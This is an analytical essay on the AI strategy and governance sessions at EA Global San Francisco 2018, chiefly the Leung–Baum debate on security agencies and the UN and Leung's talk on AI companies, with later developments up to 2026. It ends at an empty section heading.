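# AI strategy, governance and alignment talks at EA Global San Francisco 2018

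## The conference, its recordings and the state of AI governance in June 2018

EA Global is the main conference series of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, runs the series. In 2018 it held two of these conferences, in San Francisco on 8–10 June and in London on 26–28 October.

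The San Francisco meeting took place at Bespoke, an event space on Market Street. AI was one of many subjects, alongside factory farming, pandemics and the psychology of giving. The organisers planned workshops, office hours and whiteboard discussions between experts as well as talks. They selected attendees by application, pitched the content at people who already knew effective altruism well, and pointed newcomers to smaller regional events. The AI sessions therefore assumed a good deal of knowledge. At the start of one workshop, which survives as Leung and Baum's *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, Jade Leung asked whether the term "AI strategy" meant anything to the audience, and was satisfied enough with the response to go on without defining it.

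### Strategy, governance and alignment

AI alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Dewey, who in 2017 handled AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, illustrated it in a talk that year with a doctored picture of a panda. Researchers had trained image-recognition systems to label pictures as a person would, but a carefully crafted image could make such a system give a label that no person would. The larger worry was that people can easily give a machine the goal of increasing the money in a bank account but would struggle to specify most of the other things they care about.

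AI strategy, as people used the term in 2018, is the study of how powerful actors will behave as AI advances and what to do about it. Dewey's examples were governments or companies racing each other, attacking pre-emptively, or using a lead in AI to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. AI governance means the norms, processes and institutions that steer how AI is developed and used. The boundary between the terms was loose. The political scientist Allan Dafoe treated "AI strategy", "AI governance" and "AI politics" as more or less interchangeable in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

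Suppose a company is close to building a much more capable AI system and a rival is a month behind. Alignment researchers want to know whether the system will do what its engineers intend. Strategy researchers would worry that the company will release it before testing it fully, and governance researchers would ask what rule or outside body could let the company wait without being overtaken.

The technical and political problems also depend on each other. At EA Global's Boston meeting in 2017, Dafoe relayed a conjecture that alignment may not be very hard if developers have time to test the finished system, much as drug companies run trials, and may be almost impossible if they do not. If that is right, a race is dangerous even when every developer means well. But the argument depends on how hard the technical problem is, and Dewey had found that AI researchers disagreed widely about that.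 Some expected the ordinary work of making AI useful to solve alignment along the way, in which case a race would reduce safety only a little. Others saw many open problems and no way to approach them, so extra time would help only if somebody knew how to use it.

### A field still choosing its problems

Much of this thinking came from the Governance of AI Program, or GovAI, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Governing AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Creighton (2018) traces the programme to a research centre that dates from 2015 and names Dafoe and Nick Bostrom as its co-directors. Bostrom, a philosopher, had written *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea of AI escaping human control to a wide public. Dafoe, who had previously studied the causes of war, said the group had almost a dozen people.

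Their research agenda, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), reached version 1.0 on 27 August, eleven weeks after the conference, but a first draft dates from July 2017, and Dafoe had already outlined its three research clusters in the 80,000 Hours interview. The first, the technical landscape, covers how fast and how broadly AI might improve, how to measure and forecast that progress, and how difficult safety will be. The second, AI politics, covers how firms, governments, researchers and publics will pursue their own interests, with topics ranging from domestic surveillance and job losses to races between states. The third, ideal governance, covers what these actors should build, and on what values, assuming they manage to cooperate. Dafoe gives the technical landscape nineteen pages, AI politics fourteen and ideal governance four, which suggests that no one had worked out much about the institutions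 themselves.

The agenda's focus is on extreme risks from transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on society comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe lists four dangers:

- stable totalitarian rule, made possible by surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons
- war between great powers, begun on purpose to forestall a rival or by accident
- superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values
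- a slow erosion of what people value, as competition forces everyone to trade it for power and wealth

To convey the urgency, Dafoe imagines a leading lab concluding that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He asks who the lab should tell and what it should do. He sees the governance problem as having answers ready before that happens.

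The case for starting early rested partly on a survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25 per cent within two. Dafoe warned against relying on these numbers, since the respondents had no known record as forecasters. Open Philanthropy similarly put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 per cent. Both estimates were little more than informed opinion, but even a roughly one-in-ten chance of something on that scale would justify far more than a dozen researchers.

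In March 2018 GovAI published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on China's national AI strategy. Leung, a doctoral student in international relations, told Creighton about its further work on relations between companies and governments, models of technology races, and where the world's AI talent and hardware were located.

Leung told Creighton that the group lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term" to offer governments, because the uncertainties were too great, and that much of the work still consisted of framing the issues. Dafoe said in his interview that researchers were "just figuring out" which problems were most important and tractable. He advised newcomers to follow their own skills and interests rather than look for the single best question, and the written agenda likewise does not rank its topics. Dewey said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy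 was not really sure how to build the strategy field, because no academic discipline already trained people with the right mix of skills. It was clearer how to build the alignment field, since machine learning departments already had suitable researchers and grants could pay for their students.

Dafoe expected this to change quickly, and predicted that there would probably be a much more substantial research community in two years. He was reasoning by analogy with AI safety. At a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, safety was still close to taboo, and people told a story about a PhD student and supervisor who discovered only there that they were both interested in it. By the Asilomar conference in California in 2017, safety had research agendas and teams at top labs, and several people there remarked that strategy was where safety had been two years before. But this was only one precedent,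 and safety had an academic home that strategy lacked. The interview came out on 18 May 2018, but Dafoe mentions having just given a talk at EA Global in London, so he was almost certainly speaking in late 2017 and his two years ran out around the end of 2019.

The field has clearly grown, but it is harder to say when. The Future of Life Institute, which published Creighton's article, now reports more than 35 full-time staff, about three times what GovAI had then. The comparison is rough because the institute does advocacy as well as research, and a staff count from 2026 cannot show whether the field had grown by 2019. GovAI has since become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. International meetings are a poorer measure of growth because the UN was already holding conferences on AI in 2018. Its second AI for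 Good Global Summit took place shortly before the San Francisco conference, and a team from two Cambridge research centres led one of the summit's four tracks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast on AI, security and dialogue between the United States and China, comes from the sidelines of a later UN conference on AI.

### The AI sessions and their dates

Eight sessions in San Francisco touched on AI. Leung and Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, debated whether to work with security agencies and the United Nations. Leung also gave a talk on private AI companies. The evidence for this talk is Creighton's article and the session description it quotes. Two interviews covered AI risk at length: the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, with Tallinn and Nathan Labenz, and Effective Altruism's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*.

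In the other four, AI was a smaller part of the subject or came up only indirectly. Baum gave a talk of his own on how the international security community thinks about nuclear weapons, and argued that people worried about AI would need the same understanding of officials' views. As a cautionary example, he described how he had once proposed that countries might deter one another with weapons other than large nuclear arsenals. He had included biological weapons among the options and had badly misjudged how security experts would react.

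Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued in his talk, *The future of surveillance*, that technology could weaken the trade-off between privacy and security. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, lets a police officer learn whether a bag holds a bomb without learning what else is in it. Similarly, police can use cryptography to find the names that appear in phone records from all three of a series of bank robberies without collecting everybody else's. Garfinkel extended the idea to treaties, which states may be reluctant to sign because inspections can expose weapons designs or a company's trade secrets. The same difficulty came up in the workshop, where an audience member asked Baum about governments' access to the information an agreement would depend on, and he could only say that monitoring would be hard.

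Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, spoke mostly about dividing money between causes. In Effective Altruism's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he also described a new fellowship for early-career AI scientists, meant partly to persuade the field that safety work was a good career move. In Effective Altruism's *Lightning Talks (San Francisco 2018)*, Scott Garrabrant spoke about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law matters for alignment because developers usually train an AI system to score well on some measure of what they want.

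| Speaker | Affiliation | Format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung and Seth Baum | Future of Humanity Institute; GCRI | Workshop | Transcript: Leung and Baum |
| Jade Leung | Future of Humanity Institute | Talk | Description, in Creighton |
| Jaan Tallinn, with Nathan Labenz | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (co-founder) | Fireside chat | Transcript and YouTube video: *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* |
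| Nick Beckstead, with Rob Wiblin | Open Philanthropy | Fireside chat | Transcript: Effective Altruism |
| Seth Baum | GCRI | Talk | Transcript and YouTube video: Baum |
| Ben Garfinkel | Future of Humanity Institute | Talk | Transcript and YouTube video: Garfinkel |
| Holden Karnofsky, with Will MacAskill | Open Philanthropy | Fireside chat | Transcript: Effective Altruism |
| Scott Garrabrant | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Lightning talk | Transcript: Effective Altruism |

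This is not the full programme, and the recordings and transcripts do not add up to one. Leung's talk on companies shows that a session could take place and leave only a description behind. A published transcript on the same theme, Leung's *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), comes from a different EA Global talk of 2018. Readers also often group the San Francisco sessions with Dafoe's Boston talk of 2017 and with two from London in October 2018, one by Eric Drexler and the other Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*

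Six of the eight sessions have transcripts that name San Francisco, but the dates on those transcripts are less reliable. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, dates about twenty EA Global talks to 8 June 2018, many of them at 12:15 a.m. San Francisco time, before the conference had opened. Publication was slower than those dates suggest. Effective Altruism's *EA Newsletter August 7, 2018* announced MacAskill's opening talk and said more videos would follow over the coming weeks and months, and the bibliographic record for Garfinkel's surveillance talk gives 12 October.

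The Leung–Baum workshop very likely took place in June, judging by where the two speakers were, although its transcript is labelled only "Effective Altruism Global: 2018", which could also mean October. Baum was certainly in the area in June. GCRI's *June Newsletter* lists him at a San Francisco workshop on AI and the great powers on 7 June and at a Berkeley seminar he gave on 11 June. At his solo talk, a questioner mentioned a summit "in two days", evidently the meeting between the United States and North Korea on 12 June, so the talk was on 10 June, the conference's last day. Creighton independently places Leung at the San Francisco conference. During the workshop, Leung also pointed out people in the audience from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation based in Berkeley. Baum joked about having to work out whether his nonprofit must comply with Europe's new privacy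 law, which took effect on 25 May, but he could have made that joke in either month.

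## Jade Leung and Seth Baum on working with security agencies and the United Nations

Leung and Baum ran the workshop as two short debates, taking questions from the audience throughout. The first was about whether people working on AI strategy should actively engage the national security and defence parts of the US government, and the second was about whether the United Nations and similar intergovernmental bodies could be useful. Baum talked regularly to policymakers in Washington, often about nuclear weapons. Leung studied how large technology firms deal with security agencies in the United States and China. She had also spent much of her academic life studying global governance, a field she called very optimistic about international institutions, but had become pessimistic about them herself.

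### National security agencies

Baum was sceptical of what he described as the usual argument against talking to security officials, which is that if they hear AI could take over the world and kill everyone, they will remember only the part about taking over the world. Officials who worked on AI had already heard of superintelligence, which had been in the news for years, partly because of Leung's colleagues at Oxford. Most of these officials thought it would never happen, or would happen too late to be their problem. If Baum raised it, they might dismiss everything else he had to say.

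Baum therefore told officials to be careful about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm. That warning applies equally to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and more advanced AI, and he saw little risk that it would lead anyone to do the wrong thing.

Baum preferred to start with nuclear weapons, where he already had a reputation and where people are used to thinking about disasters that are very unlikely and very severe. AI matters there in the aircraft and missiles that deliver the weapons, and in the security of the computer systems that control them. He gave the example of a new American stealth bomber that could be flown without a crew. He expected the air force to keep a person on board for nuclear missions in case something went wrong.

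Leung asked how teaching officials about AI in this way would reduce risk. Baum answered that nobody wants unpredictable AI managing nuclear weapons, so it is easy to persuade officials that AI might not do what people want. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, but the bomber is weak evidence about other uses of AI. Air forces were cautious about nuclear weapons long before AI, and they may not be as cautious about AI in a drone or an intelligence database.

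Leung did not oppose all contact, but she thought that, at least at that stage, there were many ways to do damage for every useful conversation. She disagreed with Baum on two points. The first was whether security agencies were capable enough to make the world less safe by building advanced AI or getting control of somebody else's. Leung thought they were more capable than people assumed, and that it was wise to plan on that basis even if she was wrong. The second was how they would respond to a warning. She wanted to believe that defence officials could absorb an argument about long-term risk, but she knew of no case in which they had done so, and of many in which they had looked for a military advantage instead.

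Baum replied that members of the security community differ in technical skill, ideology and willingness to have such conversations, so the work is largely getting to know them. He advised newcomers to learn the details, such as why faster AI helps a fighter plane but hardly helps a bomber. Leung agreed that trust takes a long time to build and that it could make sense to start early. This weakens the case for waiting until the message is ready, because a strategist who waits may still be unknown in government by then.

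An audience member with friends at defence think tanks asked how to reach the thoughtful people there without also reaching the others. Leung said that a warning about risk was fairly harmless, because people with no interest in it would ignore it. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that agencies see such warnings as opportunities. The two claims are consistent only if the danger comes from telling officials how powerful AI could become, rather than how it could fail, and in practice it is hard to explain one without the other. She also doubted that outsiders could pick the right listeners, or that a good conversation with lower-level staff would change a decision made higher up.

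The speakers were closer on whether researchers should publish measurements of AI spending and of progress in algorithms and hardware. Leung was in favour because she thought choosing the measures would make researchers work out what they cared about, and tracking them would start a discussion about which thresholds should change people's plans. She did not think anyone could stop publication, and expected the agencies to be able to gather the figures anyway. Baum also assumed that US intelligence would get any such information it wanted. He was more concerned with how officials would interpret it, though he warned the audience not to overestimate their influence, since they were one voice among many to a large bureaucracy.

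### The United Nations and other bodies of states

Leung's first objection to multilateral institutions was that their founders assumed states were the actors that needed coordinating and had the authority to make things happen. She thought the most important actors in AI were large firms and the military and security parts of government, neither of which normally takes part in these institutions. She also thought UN bodies had a decent record only on a narrow range of tasks, such as building norms, limiting the spread of weapons and turning norms into technical standards, so she had more hope for the International Organization for Standardization than for the UN's political bodies. Her last objection was that multilateral institutions are extremely slow. She expected direct arrangements between the actors concerned, or within small clubs of them, to get results sooner.

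Baum conceded much of this. The UN often needs consensus among roughly 200 countries. He could imagine it agreeing quickly if astronomers spotted an asteroid heading for Earth, though he was not certain even then. Agreement on AI is harder because restricting it means giving up benefits, and the loss would affect countries differently.

Baum also agreed that states might not be the main actors, and cited his own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first survey of active AGI projects to focus on those three topics. He told the workshop that most of the projects were in companies or universities, and that the few government projects tended to be small. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial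 General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, later found many projects that the 2017 survey had missed, and cautioned that a project's real attributes may differ from what it publishes. Such a search would be most likely to miss projects like secret military programmes.

Baum still argued that the UN can bring countries together even if it cannot dictate or enforce the outcome, and that informal talks and norms can make countries more cooperative without an enforcer. Leung asked for the best example of such talks changing what states did. Baum did not have one, and an audience member suggested the Montreal Protocol.

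### Montreal, Kyoto and AI

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The audience member called them greenhouse gases that destroy the ozone layer, which confuses two separate effects. CFCs destroy ozone by releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere. They also cause a large amount of warming, and Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, credit the protocol with avoiding more warming than any other treaty.

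Leung thought the example proved little because states had clear reasons to sign and barely any reason not to, so the treaty may only have recorded what was happening anyway. She contrasted it with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. In that case, countries had strong economic reasons to keep emitting, and too few people believed that cutting emissions was important.

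For the United States, the evidence supports her. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made at the time, in 1985 dollars. The agency estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined in. On those numbers, acting was worthwhile whatever other countries did. For the Kyoto Protocol, influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose even if every party complied. Sunstein also points out that Europe resisted controls on CFCs and later favoured controls on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse, a pattern that is hard to explain by one side caring more about the environment.

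But Leung leaves out how long the incentives took to align. Early attempts at an agreement failed, and in the final negotiations Britain, France and Italy still urged delay. Britain was protecting a large exporter, Imperial Chemical Industries. The 50 per cent cut agreed in Montreal was a compromise between an American proposal to cut emissions by 95 per cent and a European proposal to freeze them. Developing countries won the right to increase their use of the chemicals for ten years, as well as financial help that Sunstein puts at an initial $400 million. The treaty also included the threat of trade sanctions.

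Industry resisted too. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer. In the 1970s, DuPont paid for research while urging Congress to wait two or three years for the results. In 1980 it helped set up a lobbying group against further regulation, then stopped funding its research on alternatives. It did not publicly support international limits until 1986, after British scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

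DuPont said it was following the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that money mattered too. CFCs had become barely profitable, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Customers had no reason to pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. The treaty therefore helped create some of the incentives that Leung thought had made it easy. Sunstein adds that the treaty negotiations spread information about the risks and the substitutes, and that some countries probably made large cuts only because they expected others to do the same.

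This makes the Montreal Protocol a better example for Baum than either speaker realised, but a limited one. Years of meetings achieved little until the evidence became alarming and both the most powerful state and the largest producer had reasons to want a deal.

Leung thought international cooperation would be harder on AI than it was on the Kyoto Protocol. AI has so many profitable uses that countries and companies have strong reasons to pursue it, and some of them do not believe there is a danger. She called cooperation through international institutions "astronomically bloody hard", and thought it would have a chance only if there were fewer actors, their incentives were better aligned and there were clearer ways to bind them.

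The ozone history somewhat supports the point about fewer actors, since fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC business. It is less encouraging about incentives, because DuPont could replace a dangerous product with a safer one that earned more, and AI companies have no obvious equivalent. A developer that holds back a powerful system gives up revenue, and possibly its lead, for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

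### Separating dangerous AI from the rest

Baum thought the difficulty of reaching a treaty depended on what it would cover. He saw almost no chance of an agreement to stop all AI development, and did not want one, because plenty of AI is likely to do good. The aim would be to restrict only the kinds that could cause a major catastrophe, and computer scientists would have to determine whether that is possible. If catastrophic systems would come from a distinct branch of research, governments could restrict only that branch, but if they would grow out of mainstream AI, a treaty would have to restrict work that everybody profits from.

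Leung doubted that anyone could draw a line between peaceful and military applications. She knew of no technical way to do so, and a treaty cannot limit something its drafters cannot specify. Baum answered that this was the wrong distinction, because he cared about whether a system could cause a catastrophe. He did not say how an inspector would recognise such a system. He compared monitoring AI to monitoring biological weapons, which can be made with the same equipment as vaccines. He thought monitoring becomes easier the more precisely a treaty defines what to look for.

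Two audience members were more hopeful about controlling companies. One proposed that states agree to oversee private developers, starting with rules so weak that nobody would object. Leung liked the idea but expected large technology firms to hate it and to threaten things that states care about. The other, who did AI research for a multinational, said agreements among developed countries on encryption already stopped colleagues in India from seeing some of the company's code. This example, the most concrete in the session, supports Leung's preference for small clubs, but it also shows states constraining a large firm.

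Later work has mostly distinguished AI systems by capability. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper featured in GovAI's profile of Leung, focuses on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models. These are the most advanced mainstream AI systems, so the less convenient of Baum's two possibilities has proved closer to the truth. Regulators can still single out a few developers, which is easier than policing the whole field. But a general-purpose model can serve an office and an army equally well, and a capability threshold doesn't separate those uses.

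### Governments and AI companies since 2018

Leung later went into government. According to BusinessCloud, she worked at OpenAI after GovAI, became its governance lead in June 2022, and joined what is now Britain's AI Security Institute as chief technology officer in October 2023. The government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) that she had also become the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in August 2025. She divided her time between the two jobs until the end of September 2026, when she left both for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new posts as vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

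The same announcement credits her with supporting work on national security. In 2018 she had objected to outsiders taking loosely framed warnings to American defence officials, and had mentioned that as a non-citizen she could not work for the US government anyway. The AI Security Institute does something different, so this work does not simply mean she changed her mind. The institute tests leading models before their release, in cooperation with the companies, and briefs Britain and its allies on the results. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's example suggests that people from the security world can take AI risk seriously, which Leung had said she would like to believe. However, a government hired these specialists for that purpose, and they are not typical of a defence ministry.

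A harder case arose in the United States in 2026. The AI company Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, but not for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one in September.

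Anthropic argued in part that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is very close to the message Baum had considered safe. Hegseth argued that safety restrictions could themselves make AI unreliable, because a model with too many of them might shut down in the middle of an operation. The appeals court found that persuasive. Its majority also thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

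This supports Leung's view of how defence leaders hear a warning about risk, though the test is imperfect. A public fight over a contract is very different from the patient conversations Baum had in mind, and some officials may well have agreed with Anthropic. If so, they did not prevail, which fits Leung's doubt that sympathy among lower-ranking officials would reach the people who decide. The evidence on competence is mixed. The Pentagon was able to build Claude into its systems, but it removed the product when Anthropic would not change its terms.

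The most prominent early international effort on AI took place outside the UN. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At a second summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made their own safety commitments. Such summits can be arranged in months and can include companies, which addresses two of Leung's complaints about the UN, but their declarations are not binding. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. Later that year, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, which is roughly the convening role Baum had described.

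On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
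- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham wants to reach agreement through the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Its summit will take place in Manchester that November, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The G20 is far smaller than the UN. The AI Security Institute is to propose international standards, which Leung thought was the one task that suited multilateral bodies well. Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before making the announcement. This partly addresses Leung's complaint that state institutions leave companies out, though in her other 2018 talk she went further and argued that companies should lead.

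The proposal does not address her complaint about the military, because none of its four aims covers what governments themselves may do with AI, the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Burnham has not announced any way to enforce the compact, so for now it depends on countries cooperating once somebody brings them together, as Baum hopes they will.

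## Jade Leung on the role of AI companies in governance

Leung's other San Francisco session was about the companies that build AI. According to Creighton, she described private industry's already large role in AI development and argued that any plan for governing AI had to include companies. The reasons given in the session description were that companies were doing the most advanced research and that no other prominent actors had "expressed ambitions to develop AGI".

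This claim is modest because it leaves open how companies should be involved. Leung went much further in her next EA Global talk, almost certainly in London that October, where she argued that companies should lead. Creighton's account doesn't show that Leung already held that view in June.

*Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis, includes some of the figures behind the June claim. In 2017 Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion. The US government's 2019 budget allocated $5.3 billion to autonomous and unmanned systems. This comparison favors the companies, because their totals cover all their research, while the government's covers one field. A fairer measure is the share of AI papers each produced, which in 2017 was twice as large for corporate labs as for government-funded labs.

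The talk drew on GovAI research called Firm-Government Cooperation, about how AI companies and national governments were likely to deal with each other. Slides by Dafoe (2019) list a related project by Leung and three other researchers on what levers the US government has over AI companies. Leung also spoke in Cambridge in February 2019. In the abstract of *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, Leung (2019) asks whether people would rather the US government, Google, the Chinese government or Baidu had such a system. The abstract also treats the largest governments as likely developers, which the description of the San Francisco talk did not.

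### Whether governments can lead

In the London talk, Leung accepted the usual case for governments, which is that only they can pass laws, they have a duty to provide public goods, and people see them as the legitimate political authority. But she doubted that they could lead while the rules for AI were still taking shape. AI crosses borders, so no government has jurisdiction over all of it. Laws tend to treat a technology as fixed and soon go out of date. Governments also lack the expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late.

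A reader on the EA Forum replied that this was a straw man, because a government can set broad principles and leave specialists to write the detailed rules. It can also require a company to show that it has taken suitable precautions without prescribing them, or make senior managers legally responsible. The reader's examples included Britain's nuclear regulator.

A duty to demonstrate safety answers the worry about outdated laws fairly well, because it can survive a change in the technology. It does less about the lack of expertise, since someone in government still has to judge whether the demonstration is convincing. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of engineering practice, but AI had nothing comparable in 2018. Governments can hire experts, as Britain did for the AI Security Institute, but the institute still depends on companies for access to their models.

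The history of the European Union's AI Act supports her point about speed. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The original draft focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028.

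However, the Act also weakens her claim that governments are ill-equipped to lead. It binds American companies that offer their models in Europe, so governments with a large enough market can regulate companies beyond their borders. The delay matters most if dangerous systems arrive before the rules are in place, because the companies' own decisions, good or bad, would then carry more weight for a while.

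Markus Anderljung, a colleague of Leung's at GovAI, gave his view in the forum discussion of Leung's talk, after the Commission had published its proposal. He thought the situation had changed a good deal since 2018. Governments and companies were under more pressure to act, and people had a better idea of what sensible AI policy looked like. This made him less inclined to believe that governments were ill-equipped or that companies were better placed. He also thought the question was too broad. Companies might be best at helping to develop technical standards that later inform legislation, but he would not expect them to work out how the United States should update its antitrust law. He described these as quick takes that others at GovAI might disagree with.

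### Whether companies would do better

Leung argues that AI companies should have a role in governance. Their researchers see new capabilities first, so they are most likely to anticipate where the technology is going and design rules that fit it. Multinational companies are also used to working across borders, with staff, suppliers and customers in many countries.

AI companies do have an information advantage, but that doesn't settle who should lead. The company that knows the most about a risk may also lose the most from a strict rule, which is a reason to make it disclose what it knows. A company that operates in many countries still can't bind its competitors, so a lab that delays a release for safety testing may be overtaken.

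Another forum reader suggested self-regulatory organisations as a natural extension of Leung's position. These are industry bodies that write rules for their members and can discipline those who break them. Such a body could discipline the lab that refuses to wait, but only if the lab cannot leave. A government would probably have to make membership compulsory, so the arrangement would be a compromise between company leadership and regulation.

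An audience member in London agreed with Leung's argument but worried that AI labs are not democratic. Leung answered that it might be worth giving up some democratic control for an institution that moves faster and designs better rules. She added that only a handful of labs were critically important, so it was feasible to find out what their founders thought and lobby them. Some founders had been consistent in public about these issues, which gave her some hope. She admitted she had no solution if a lab went the wrong way.

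Identifying the important labs is harder than this suggests. Her thesis lists seven companies whose AI capabilities vastly exceeded everyone else's: Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Baidu. It leaves out OpenAI, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Anyone who had spent 2018 winning over the heads of those seven would have had to start again with the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

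There is also some evidence that the public would not accept her trade. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, and preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation. The institute campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions may have favoured that answer. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety and rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", though he supported the limits Anthropic was defending.

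### Whether companies have the right incentives

Leung assumed that companies care about profit and argued that this can push them towards the public interest. Companies that stay out of policymaking can end up with expensive rules, as she thought had happened in American biotechnology, with its bans on certain products and its export controls. To avoid such rules, a company might do early what a government would later demand. Customers and employees can also punish a company for behaviour they dislike. In the most extreme scenarios, companies need markets and stable societies to survive.

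Lobbying against expensive rules is a cheaper way for a company to avoid them, which weakens the argument about regulation. DuPont lobbied against rules on CFCs for years. The argument about survival is also weakened, because a lab that cuts corners keeps the whole commercial benefit of being first but shares the risk with everyone else.

Public pressure is the most convincing of these incentives, but it works better on some problems than others. An audience member asked why companies that had failed to fix biased algorithms should do any better on larger questions. Leung thought they had probably not faced enough pressure over bias, partly because researchers disagreed about what a fair algorithm was, which made failures hard to define and measure. If so, pressure should be even weaker for a catastrophe that has not happened. Anderljung agreed that companies have some incentives to act well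 and that outsiders can strengthen them, but he was not sure that these outweigh companies' other incentives. He did not think Leung had believed in 2018 that they did, either.

She also argued that companies already do a lot of governing without calling it that. For example, companies that make DNA to order began screening orders for signs of malicious use. Screening became US policy a couple of years after most American suppliers had adopted it. But the US government's 2010 guidance only recommended screening, so a supplier that skipped it broke no law. Voluntary screening does little to stop a malicious customer who can find one supplier that doesn't screen.

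Her other main example was encryption. She said that companies including IBM had done the early research that brought strong encryption to market, and that their work largely became the American standard. She gave a more complicated account in her thesis, finished the following year. The government asked for candidates for a national standard in 1975, and IBM submitted an algorithm called Lucifer. At the insistence of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, IBM cut the length of its key by more than half before the government adopted it in 1977. An attacker can break such a code by trying every possible key, and each bit removed halves the number of keys to try. Campaigners eventually broke the standard this way with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

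Something similar happened with digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The government's standards agency first proposed the RSA algorithm, which most of the market already used, but the NSA objected and offered its own. More than 100 companies, trade associations and individuals commented, the vast majority of them critically, but the agency adopted the NSA's design in 1994. Industry sometimes won. In 1988, the agency renewed the older standard, which banks relied on, over the NSA's objections. On the whole, though, this history supports Leung's view that companies have the technical skill but undermines the idea that they were in charge, since the government asked for the older standard and the NSA weakened it.

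### Google's employees and Leung's predictions

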